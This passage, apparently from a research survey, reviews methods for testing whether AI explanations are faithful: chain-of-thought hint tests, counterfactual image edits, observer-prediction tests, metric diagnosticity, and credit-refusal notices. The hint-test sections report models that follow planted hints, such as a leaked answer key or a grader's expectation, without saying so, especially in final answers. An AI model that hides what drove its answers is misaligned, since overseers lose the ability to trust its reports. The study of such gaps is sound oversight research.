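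Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The answers switched to the option suggested by a text hint in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
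|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These figures don't show that models have become more faithful since Anthropic's study. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 74.8% in the second. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

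The definition of faithfulness makes a large difference to the measured rate. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised it to 82.6%, while a single stricter judge, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third.

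The experimenter also has to decide which text counts as the explanation. In 55.4% of the 10,506 switched answers in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the model's reasoning mentioned the hint but its final answer to the user did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Young describes a similar gap as systematic suppression, which goes further than the evidence, because a final answer is usually a short summary and a model may leave out the hint along with most of its other reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer doesn't learn from it that the hint played a part.

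Mentioning the hint doesn't prove faithfulness either, because the test covers only switched answers. A model that credited the hint every time, whether or not it mattered, would get a perfect score. Chua and Evans (2025) checked for this in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged one kind of hint in 59.4% of switched answers, but only 63.0% of its acknowledgements came with a switch. In the rest, R1 named the hint as an influence although it would have given the same answer without it.

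Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested models in conditions closer to how people now use them. The hints were about the user's preferences, such as political views, and appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as a set of emails. To pass the test, a model had to state in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor its answer, because a model can mention a preference without saying that it acted on it. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the same text came from a tool than when it came from the user, with gaps ranging from 8 to 77 percentage points. Rates also fell when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history.

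Some of the unmentioned hints in this study may have had no influence. Each scenario came in two versions with opposing preferences as hints, so a model that ignored the hints and took the same side in both versions would match the hint half the time. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm stance without any hint, but a model whose answers vary between the two sides can still match the hint by chance.

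The test also works only on models that sometimes change their answers to follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models Young tested still switched to the hinted option 20% to 45% of the time on average, so the test remains usable for many models. If a model rarely switches, the test covers only the few cases where it does, and those may not be typical.

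### Does leaving out a hint make the stated reasons false?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that the cue test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A few sentences can't report everything that influenced an answer. A model that cites two facts from chemistry without mentioning the professor may still have used those facts.

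They ran the cue test on three small language models, using hints from a professor, metadata, and black squares that marked an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then applied other tests to the failed explanations. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases, the model had needed its written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

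Their second experiment measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. It compares the model's probability for the hinted option, B, under different combinations of question and reasoning:

- **direct effect** = P(B with the hint and the original reasoning) − P(B with no hint and the original reasoning)
- **indirect effect** = P(B with no hint and the reasoning written after the hint) − P(B with no hint and the original reasoning)

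In an invented example, the model gives B a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises this to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the hint but supplying the reasoning written with it gives 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning influenced the answer rather than only justifying a decision the model had already made. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger.

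An indirect effect shows that the model used the text, but the text may still be a bad explanation. If the professor's opinion led the model to write a one-sided argument for B, the argument could have a large indirect effect, and a reader still wouldn't learn why it was one-sided. In every case in the cue test, the model chose a different option when it saw the same question without the hint, so a reader who concludes that the chemistry was enough to produce B is wrong, and the explanation encouraged that conclusion. I think this is the best reply to the objection, and it holds even if the model used the stated reasons.

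Some evidence also suggests that hints make the written reasoning matter less. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the reasoning steps that affected a model's answer in 100 examples, with and without a hint. Far fewer steps mattered with the hint, even in the 37 examples where the model already agreed with it. In five examples the model resisted the hint, and the number of steps that mattered hardly changed. The drop may partly reflect confidence, since a single step is less likely to change the answer when the hint has made the model nearly certain.

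Zaman and Srivastava's third experiment is less convincing. They generated 128 explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. If n of the answers switched and c of those came with a mention, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, more attempts made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness in the professor case is incompleteness, because the model does mention the hint if it gets enough chances.

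But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The user normally sees one explanation, which leaves the hint out 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that their measure doesn't merely pick out lucky runs, because luck would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But luck would produce different growth if the starting rates differed. At a rate of 0.1% per explanation, the chance after 16 attempts is still only 1.6%, so the curve would look flat.

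Their automatic judge was also weak. It found only 31% of the explanations that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the explanations it flagged actually mentioned it. These errors don't undermine their main point, because they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the first set of tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words. An explanation that fails a cue test left out something that changed the answer. That is a serious fault if an auditor is looking for improper influences, but it doesn't establish that the reasons in the explanation are false.

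### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank make a broader objection, which applies to cue tests and to most other tests of written explanations:

1. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process that produced the answer.
2. These tests compare only outputs, namely the answers and explanations that a model gives before and after an edit.
3. A model could produce consistent outputs even if the process that writes its explanations had nothing to do with the process that chooses its answers.
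4. So the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

The third premise is right, so no number of passed tests can prove an explanation faithful. The tests can still provide some evidence about the process. When a planted hint flips an answer, the experimenter learns that the process responds to the hint, without examining the model's internals. Such experiments are good evidence about which inputs an answer depends on, but much weaker evidence about the steps in between, as with the two sorting programs.

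Self-consistency across similar inputs isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness either, as the classifier that relied on "finch" only when the name was present showed.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight existing tests on 11 models. GPT-2, the weakest, hardly ever changed its answer when they edited its input or reasoning. On one task, it therefore scored 100% on the cue test, because their version counts an unchanged answer as a pass. It scored 0% on the test that replaces the reasoning with dots, because that test counts an unchanged answer as a failure. Both scores result from the model's insensitivity to edits and provide almost no evidence about its explanations.

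Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It calculates these contributions with SHAP rather than editing the input to look for a changed answer. The score is low if "finch" contributes most to the answer but "brilliant" contributes most to the explanation. They accept that this too measures self-consistency. It can also give a true explanation a low score, because writing a sentence may require words that the decision didn't. For example, a model that relied only on "finch" for its answer would also need "peter" to write that the review mentions Peter Finch.

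### Editing the picture an explanation describes

An experimenter can let the explanation choose the edit. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, did this for models that answer questions about images. Their method, EDCT, has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question about a picture, then ask for its reasons.
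2. Have a language model extract the visual features that the reasons cite, such as a yellow traffic light.
3. Have an image editor change one of those features, for example by making the light green.
4. Ask the original question again. A judge gives one point if the new answer fits the change and one if the new explanation reflects it, and multiplies the two.

The product is 1 only if both are right, and the final score is the average over the cited features. On 120 pictures, five models scored between 0.435 and 0.674. The highest score, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell to 0.555 when a different language model extracted the features and judged the results.

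The original method assumed that changing a cited feature should change the output predictably, but a model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen should still identify it without the headlights. The fuller version, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), by Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, accepts an unchanged answer if the rest of the picture supports it and the new explanation no longer cites what the editor removed. It also uses software to check that each edit stayed mostly within the intended area. On 300 pictures, six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60. Two people judged 100 of the edits and agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched their judgement on 83 of those 88.

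This correction prevents some false failures but allows a new kind of false pass. Suppose a model recognizes a tennis match by the court, but its explanation attributes the answer to the racket's strings. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface. The model still answers "tennis" and its new explanation cites the court, so it gets a full score even though its first explanation was false. Ding and colleagues say that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

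A failed test can also be ambiguous. In one of their examples, a model still cited a racket's strings after the editor removed them from the picture. It may have been relying on what rackets usually look like, in which case its first explanation was probably wrong too. Or it may have used the strings in the first picture and misread the second.

### Does the explanation help someone predict the model?

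Prediction tests avoid having to decide whether an explanation mentions the right thing. An observer reads a model's answer to one question and tries to predict its answer to a similar one, with and without the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, Mayne's team measure the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

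If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A negative gain means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

The team tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five other language models as observers. The questions came from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For each question, the team looked for a real record in the same dataset that differed in no more than two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Using real records avoids edits that produce medically impossible patients. The two-feature limit keeps the second question close enough to the first that the observer doesn't need to guess what else the model knows. The team used 7,000 pairs.

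Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Average gains were smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and largest for diabetes, at 42.8%. Randomness limits the gain because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 77.8% and the gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

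For the ten models whose results the paper lists, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, which the average does not show. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

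### Gains that don't come from the model's reasons

An observer's predictions can improve without the observer learning why the model answered as it did. Suppose a model gives the same answer to both questions in 80% of pairs, and an observer who expects too many changes is right 75% of the time. A confident explanation might persuade the observer to always predict the same answer for both questions. Accuracy would then rise to 80%, a gain of 20% of the possible improvement, whatever reasons the explanation gave. Mayne's team reached the same conclusions with other baselines, so this effect is unlikely to account for the whole result.

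Explanations can also teach the observer about the task. To measure this, the team replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

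The model's own explanations were better in every family, but another model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence that a model has special knowledge of its own reasoning, though the explanations could still be true. If nearly every model predicts diabetes from blood sugar, an explanation that one model writes about blood sugar is also true of the others. The comparison can't distinguish explanations that describe shared reasoning from those that help only by giving general information about diabetes.

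Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outside observer can't get from its behaviour. They also mention a simpler possibility, that models pick up facts about their own habits during training. An outsider might learn the same facts from enough examples.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Would this change your answer?*, as part of a larger project called CHIVE. They trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. After this training, the other model predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. This result is compatible with Mayne's, because Mayne's outside models had no such training. Together, the two studies suggest that a model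 may start with better information about itself, but that other models may be able to acquire it.

CHIVE, released in August 2026, looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use instead of planting hints. One language model reads another's responses, picks out something odd, and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and counts how often the behaviour recurs. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 misread a short program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma 3 misread the program in 1 of 30 responses, so the names had apparently caused the mistake.

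Each investigation produces an explanation and a set of claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen's team use the measured effects of the edits as the answer key, rather than the explanation, which may be partly wrong. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought each was worth testing.

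The team then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activations would help an observer tell true claims from false ones. They tried sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three improved on reading the conversation alone, for either model or any of the three families of observer. The descriptions usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where a link existed. A description can therefore be accurate about what is active inside a model and still fail a prediction test, because the observer has to guess whether the behaviour depends on the feature.

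The result of a prediction test can also depend on the observer's ability. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write fuller explanations of their own behaviour, including examples of edits that would change it. These explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the examples were specific, confident and often wrong. Strong observers could often have made better predictions from the conversation alone, so they had more accuracy to lose by believing the explanations.

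## What to do when faithfulness tests disagree

Faithfulness tests can give opposite results for the same explanations. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared four explanations of why a classifier gave a positive label to "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The sufficiency test ranked occlusion's explanation first and LIME's last. Another test deletes words in the order the explanation ranks them until the label changes, and gives better scores to explanations that need fewer deletions. It ranked LIME's explanation first and occlusion's last.

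Shanklin and colleagues call two tests **rank-non-equivalent** if, for at least one model output, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model has four features, all present, and a score of 20. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2, and feature 4 by 1. The table compares three attributions. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two highest-ranked features.

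| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The first predicts every single removal exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so its sufficiency is 19, the worst of the three. These numbers are exact, so more careful measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement. One such case is enough to meet the definition, so meeting it doesn't show how often two tests disagree in practice.

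Some researchers have responded by measuring how often each test is wrong. Shanklin's team instead ask what the explanation was supposed to claim.

### Testing the tests

An early study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), used methods from psychological testing to evaluate removal tests on an image classifier. It measured how consistently each test ranked four explanation methods and an edge detector from one image to the next, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

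The order of removal could also reverse the ranking of methods. When the team removed the highest-ranked pixels first, SHAP or gradient × input scored best, depending on what replaced the pixels. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the edge detector was among the best, although it ignores the model.

The edge detector's success shows a clear fault in the test. Results that vary between images are harder to interpret, because one method may really be more faithful on some images and another on others. Even consistent results wouldn't prove much, since a test can be consistently wrong.

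Chan and his co-authors proposed a more direct measure. The **diagnosticity** of a test is how often it scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one:

D = P(the test prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Choosing between two explanations by coin toss has a diagnosticity of 0.5. If a test never ties and the experimenter has no idea beforehand which explanation is more faithful, the test's diagnosticity is also the probability that the explanation it scores higher is the more faithful one.

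Calculating D requires pairs of explanations in which we already know which one is more faithful, but that is what the tests are meant to find out. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox. To get around it, they paired explanations from established methods, such as LIME and gradients, with random numbers, assuming the established method was very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if the chance of a wrongly labelled pair is below ε, the estimate of D is off by less than ε, but they couldn't measure ε. Basu and Chakraborty found gradient explanations that scored below random ones, which could mean either that the explanations were unfaithful or that the test was flawed.

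Chan's team used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. Comprehensiveness had an average diagnosticity of 77% for BERT and 76% for a simpler network, and sufficiency had 74% and 75%. A test that checks only whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the label scored 8% and 10%. These scores are far below the 50% expected from chance because deleting one word rarely changes the label, and ties counted as failures.

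These figures don't carry over well to other settings. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of only 0.394 for a normalized version of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for the corresponding version of sufficiency, and the scores varied more between tasks than between explanation methods. Telling an explanation from random numbers is also easier than telling two sensible explanations apart, which is what a developer choosing between LIME and integrated gradients needs a test to do.

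### Editing a fact to make an answer key

Random text can't serve as the unfaithful explanation when explanations are in words, because it wouldn't read as an explanation at all. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make both explanations sensible and change the model instead:

1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make two edited copies of a language model. One has the new fact that Rihanna is a researcher, the other that she is a lawyer. Both should now answer no, for different reasons.
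3. Write an explanation to match each edit, such as "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer".
4. Apply the test to both explanations on the first copy. The test is right if it gives the researcher explanation the higher score. A tie counts as half.

The other three tasks follow the same plan. In the analogy task, Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France, either because both are capitals or because both are cities in those countries. In the counting task, two of "apple, dog, grape" are fruit, and the count is still two after an edit makes the dog a fruit and the apple an animal. In one example from the multi-hop task, which needs several steps of reasoning, an actor named Baldwin has fewer children than Eastwood, who has seven, whether the edit gives Baldwin three or four.

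Zaman and Srivastava applied this benchmark to tests of written explanations, including Lanham's four ways of damaging a chain of thought. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and then Gemma 2 (9 billion):

| Task | Replace reasoning with dots (filler tokens) | Cut reasoning short | Insert a mistake | Reword the reasoning | CC-SHAP on the reasoning | Help an observer predict the answer |
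|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact check | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.501 / 0.507 |
| Analogy | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.501 / 0.501 |
| Counting | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.499 / 0.500 |
| Multi-hop | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

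The filler-token test was the only one to do significantly better than chance on every task with both models.

The first four tests originally gave a yes-or-no result, depending on whether the damage changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava instead used a continuous score, the fall in the model's probability for its original answer. For example, with Qwen on fact checking, this raised the filler-token test's diagnosticity from exactly 0.500 to 0.828. The prediction test also gives yes-or-no results, which helps explain why its diagnosticity stayed so close to 0.5.

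A test that scores 0.500 may choose wrongly half the time or hardly ever choose. An earlier version of the paper counted a tie as a failure, and in that version the yes-or-no filler-token test scored 0.008 on the same task. If the underlying results were the same in both versions, the two scores imply that the test told the explanations apart in fewer than 2% of pairs.

The conclusion in the earlier version was also more pessimistic: all the tests often failed to beat chance. The continuous filler-token test scored 0.280 with Gemma on fact checking in that version and 0.893 in the final one. According to the final paper, results depend heavily on whether a rise in the model's confidence after the damage counts as a change or counts against the explanation, which may explain the reversal. The benchmark therefore depends on its own scoring choices, much like the tests it evaluates.

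### Is the answer key right?

The labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are correct only if the edited model answered no because Rihanna is a researcher. In the main experiments, each edit was a sentence in the prompt stating a new fact, and the model's parameters stayed the same. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half the analogy pairs, so they regard the analogy results as unreliable. Even a good result on this check doesn't show that the model used the fact to reach its answer, since the matching explanation could be more probable because it resembles the prompt.

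They also tried MEMIT, which edits the model's parameters. By the same check, these edits worked better on analogy and counting but much worse on fact checking. The filler-token test then scored 0.498 on fact checking, possibly because the edits failed. But its counting score also fell, from 0.630 to 0.496, even though the edits there worked better. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the filler-token test scored between 0.485 and 0.528, and rewording did best overall. Those explanations often didn't mention the edited fact, so some of their labels may be wrong. The filler-token test's lead in the main table is therefore much less secure than it looks.

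The way the test is scored is another reason for doubt. The score is the probability of the answer after the explanation, minus its probability after the dots. In an invented example, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 after the researcher explanation, 0.80 after the lawyer explanation and 0.60 after three dots. The scores are 0.35 and 0.20. Because the same 0.60 is subtracted from both, the comparison depends only on which explanation gives the answer a higher probability.

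One variant of the test replaces the whole explanation with a single short string of symbols, as in this example. With Qwen on fact checking, this variant scored 0.948 whether the symbols were dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks, as expected if the symbols cancel out. In the original version, the two strings of dots differ only in length. An explanation that repeats a fact from the prompt usually leaves the model more confident than one that contradicts it. That difference is enough to do well on this benchmark, but a persuasive false explanation could also make the model more confident.

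The benchmark also can't evaluate the cue test, because that test requires the model to write a new explanation after the input changes, and the benchmark supplies prewritten explanations.

### Deciding what an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test down into three choices. The experimenter decides which altered inputs to compare with the original (the comparisons), what change in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment rule), and how to combine the results (the aggregation). In symbols, for an explanation e of the output at x,

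faithfulness = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with each comparison ω drawn from a distribution ν

Here ν chooses the comparisons, ℓ assesses each one and 𝒜 aggregates the assessments. The team rewrote eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. These are five of them:

| Test | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the change in score | Mean |
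| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, replaced with baseline values | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Low-ranked features changed at random | The score hardly moves in either direction | Mean |

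Even similar tests differ when written this way. Sufficiency and the prediction gap both check that the rest of the input doesn't matter much. But if changing the rest raises the model's score, the explanation does better on sufficiency and worse on the prediction gap.

Shanklin's team use this framework to argue that the disagreement comes from an incomplete requirement:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate.
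2. An attribution or a rationale doesn't come with a definite claim.
3. The eight tests share a standard of accuracy, which is how the model scores the original input and the altered ones. They differ in the claim they attribute to the explanation, the alternatives they consider and how they combine the results.
4. These are differences in what the tests measure. They are not errors in measuring the same thing.
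5. So the way to resolve a disagreement is to ask which claim suits the explanation's purpose. Looking for the most accurate test won't settle it.

The four-feature example supports step 4, since its scores contain no error. Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because the framework includes only tests that use a fixed model's scores on the original and altered inputs, which guarantees that they share that standard. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and tests of internal steps. Someone who thinks "Danish" must come from "Denmark" inside the model, and not directly from "Copenhagen", is using a different standard of faithfulness from the one these tests share. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and their argument is convincing for those.

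### Reasons for refusing credit

Their main case is the notice that a United States lender must send when it refuses an application. The notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the CFPB's commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it describes more than four as unlikely to help.

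In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons. Their method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. According to Shanklin's team, the method groups related features into factors, then changes the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, in every possible order. The notice names the factors with the largest average effect on the score.

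Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices of a given length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. A notice that the procedure selects therefore always gets the top score on that test, so the score is no evidence that the notice is faithful. The proof also shows which choices someone has to justify, including the reference profile and how to treat factors that act together.

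**The reference profile** can change which reason comes first. Suppose each percentage point of available credit in use adds 0.05 to the risk score, and each missing year of credit history adds 0.5. An applicant uses 80% of the available credit and has two years of history. Compared with someone barely approved, at 70% and six years, credit use accounts for 0.5 and history for 2. Compared with an excellent applicant, at 10% and eight years, credit use accounts for 3.5 and history for 3. (These numbers are invented.)

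Shanklin's team argue that the reference should be close to the line between approval and refusal. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. One of the official examples also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, though their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

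This narrows the choice without settling it, because applicants can be close to the line for different reasons. It also leaves open which reason the notice should name. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages over several approved references and points out that the Shapley calculation determines neither the references nor the wording of the notice. For example, if a group of features about revolving credit has the largest share, the true reason could be high use of the available credit, a high balance or a low limit.

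**Factors that act together** are harder to deal with. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither does so alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley shares divide the 4 equally, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice listing the top two reasons leaves both out. Yet correcting either one would lower the score by 4, more than correcting the late payments or the inquiries would. If the record of heavy credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

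Shanklin's team compare the first two readings in this table, and the third follows from the same numbers:

| Meaning of "principal reasons" | Two reasons named | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley shares | Late payments and inquiries | 3 and 2.5, against 2 and 2 |
| Largest gains from correcting one factor alone | Short history and heavy credit use | 4 each, against 3 and 2.5 |
| Largest gain from correcting both named factors | Late payments, plus either short history or heavy credit use | 7, against 5.5 for the first notice and 4 for the second |

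The law doesn't specify which meaning is right. Shapley shares avoid counting the same 4 points twice, but the law doesn't require lenders to report shares of responsibility. Single corrections are more useful to an applicant in this case, but they credit neither of two factors when either alone is enough for a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference near the line but doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. In this example, the lender could avoid the problem by listing all four factors as reasons.

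### Error rates need a definite claim

Calculating diagnosticity requires knowing which explanation in each pair is more faithful. For the first two notices in the table, that depends on how "principal reasons" is defined. A test that always ranked explanations with larger Shapley shares higher would order this pair correctly under the first reading and incorrectly under the second.

Chan's comparison with random numbers mostly avoids this difficulty, because random numbers are wrong on almost any reading. For the same reason, it is little help in choosing between explanations that are each right on some reading. Zaman and Srivastava's edits specify a claim, that the model relied on a particular fact, but their check on the edits doesn't establish that the claim is true.

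Once the claim is definite, the test's error rate matters. If the lender chooses single corrections, it has to measure each one by running the model on a record with one factor replaced. That record may describe a person who could not exist, such as someone with a two-year credit history and ten years of on-time payments. The model's score for it may be as hard to interpret as its score for a fragment of a review. The lender needs to know how often the test picks the wrong notice because of such records.

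Chan and colleagues suggest checking faithfulness tests on simple models, such as linear regression, whose faithful explanation is known. That would be a good start but not enough for this lender, because in a linear model without interactions, a factor's Shapley share equals the gain from correcting it, so all three readings give the same two reasons. The lender would need a model with known interactions, like the one between short history and heavy credit use, to find out whether a test measures the claim the lender chose.
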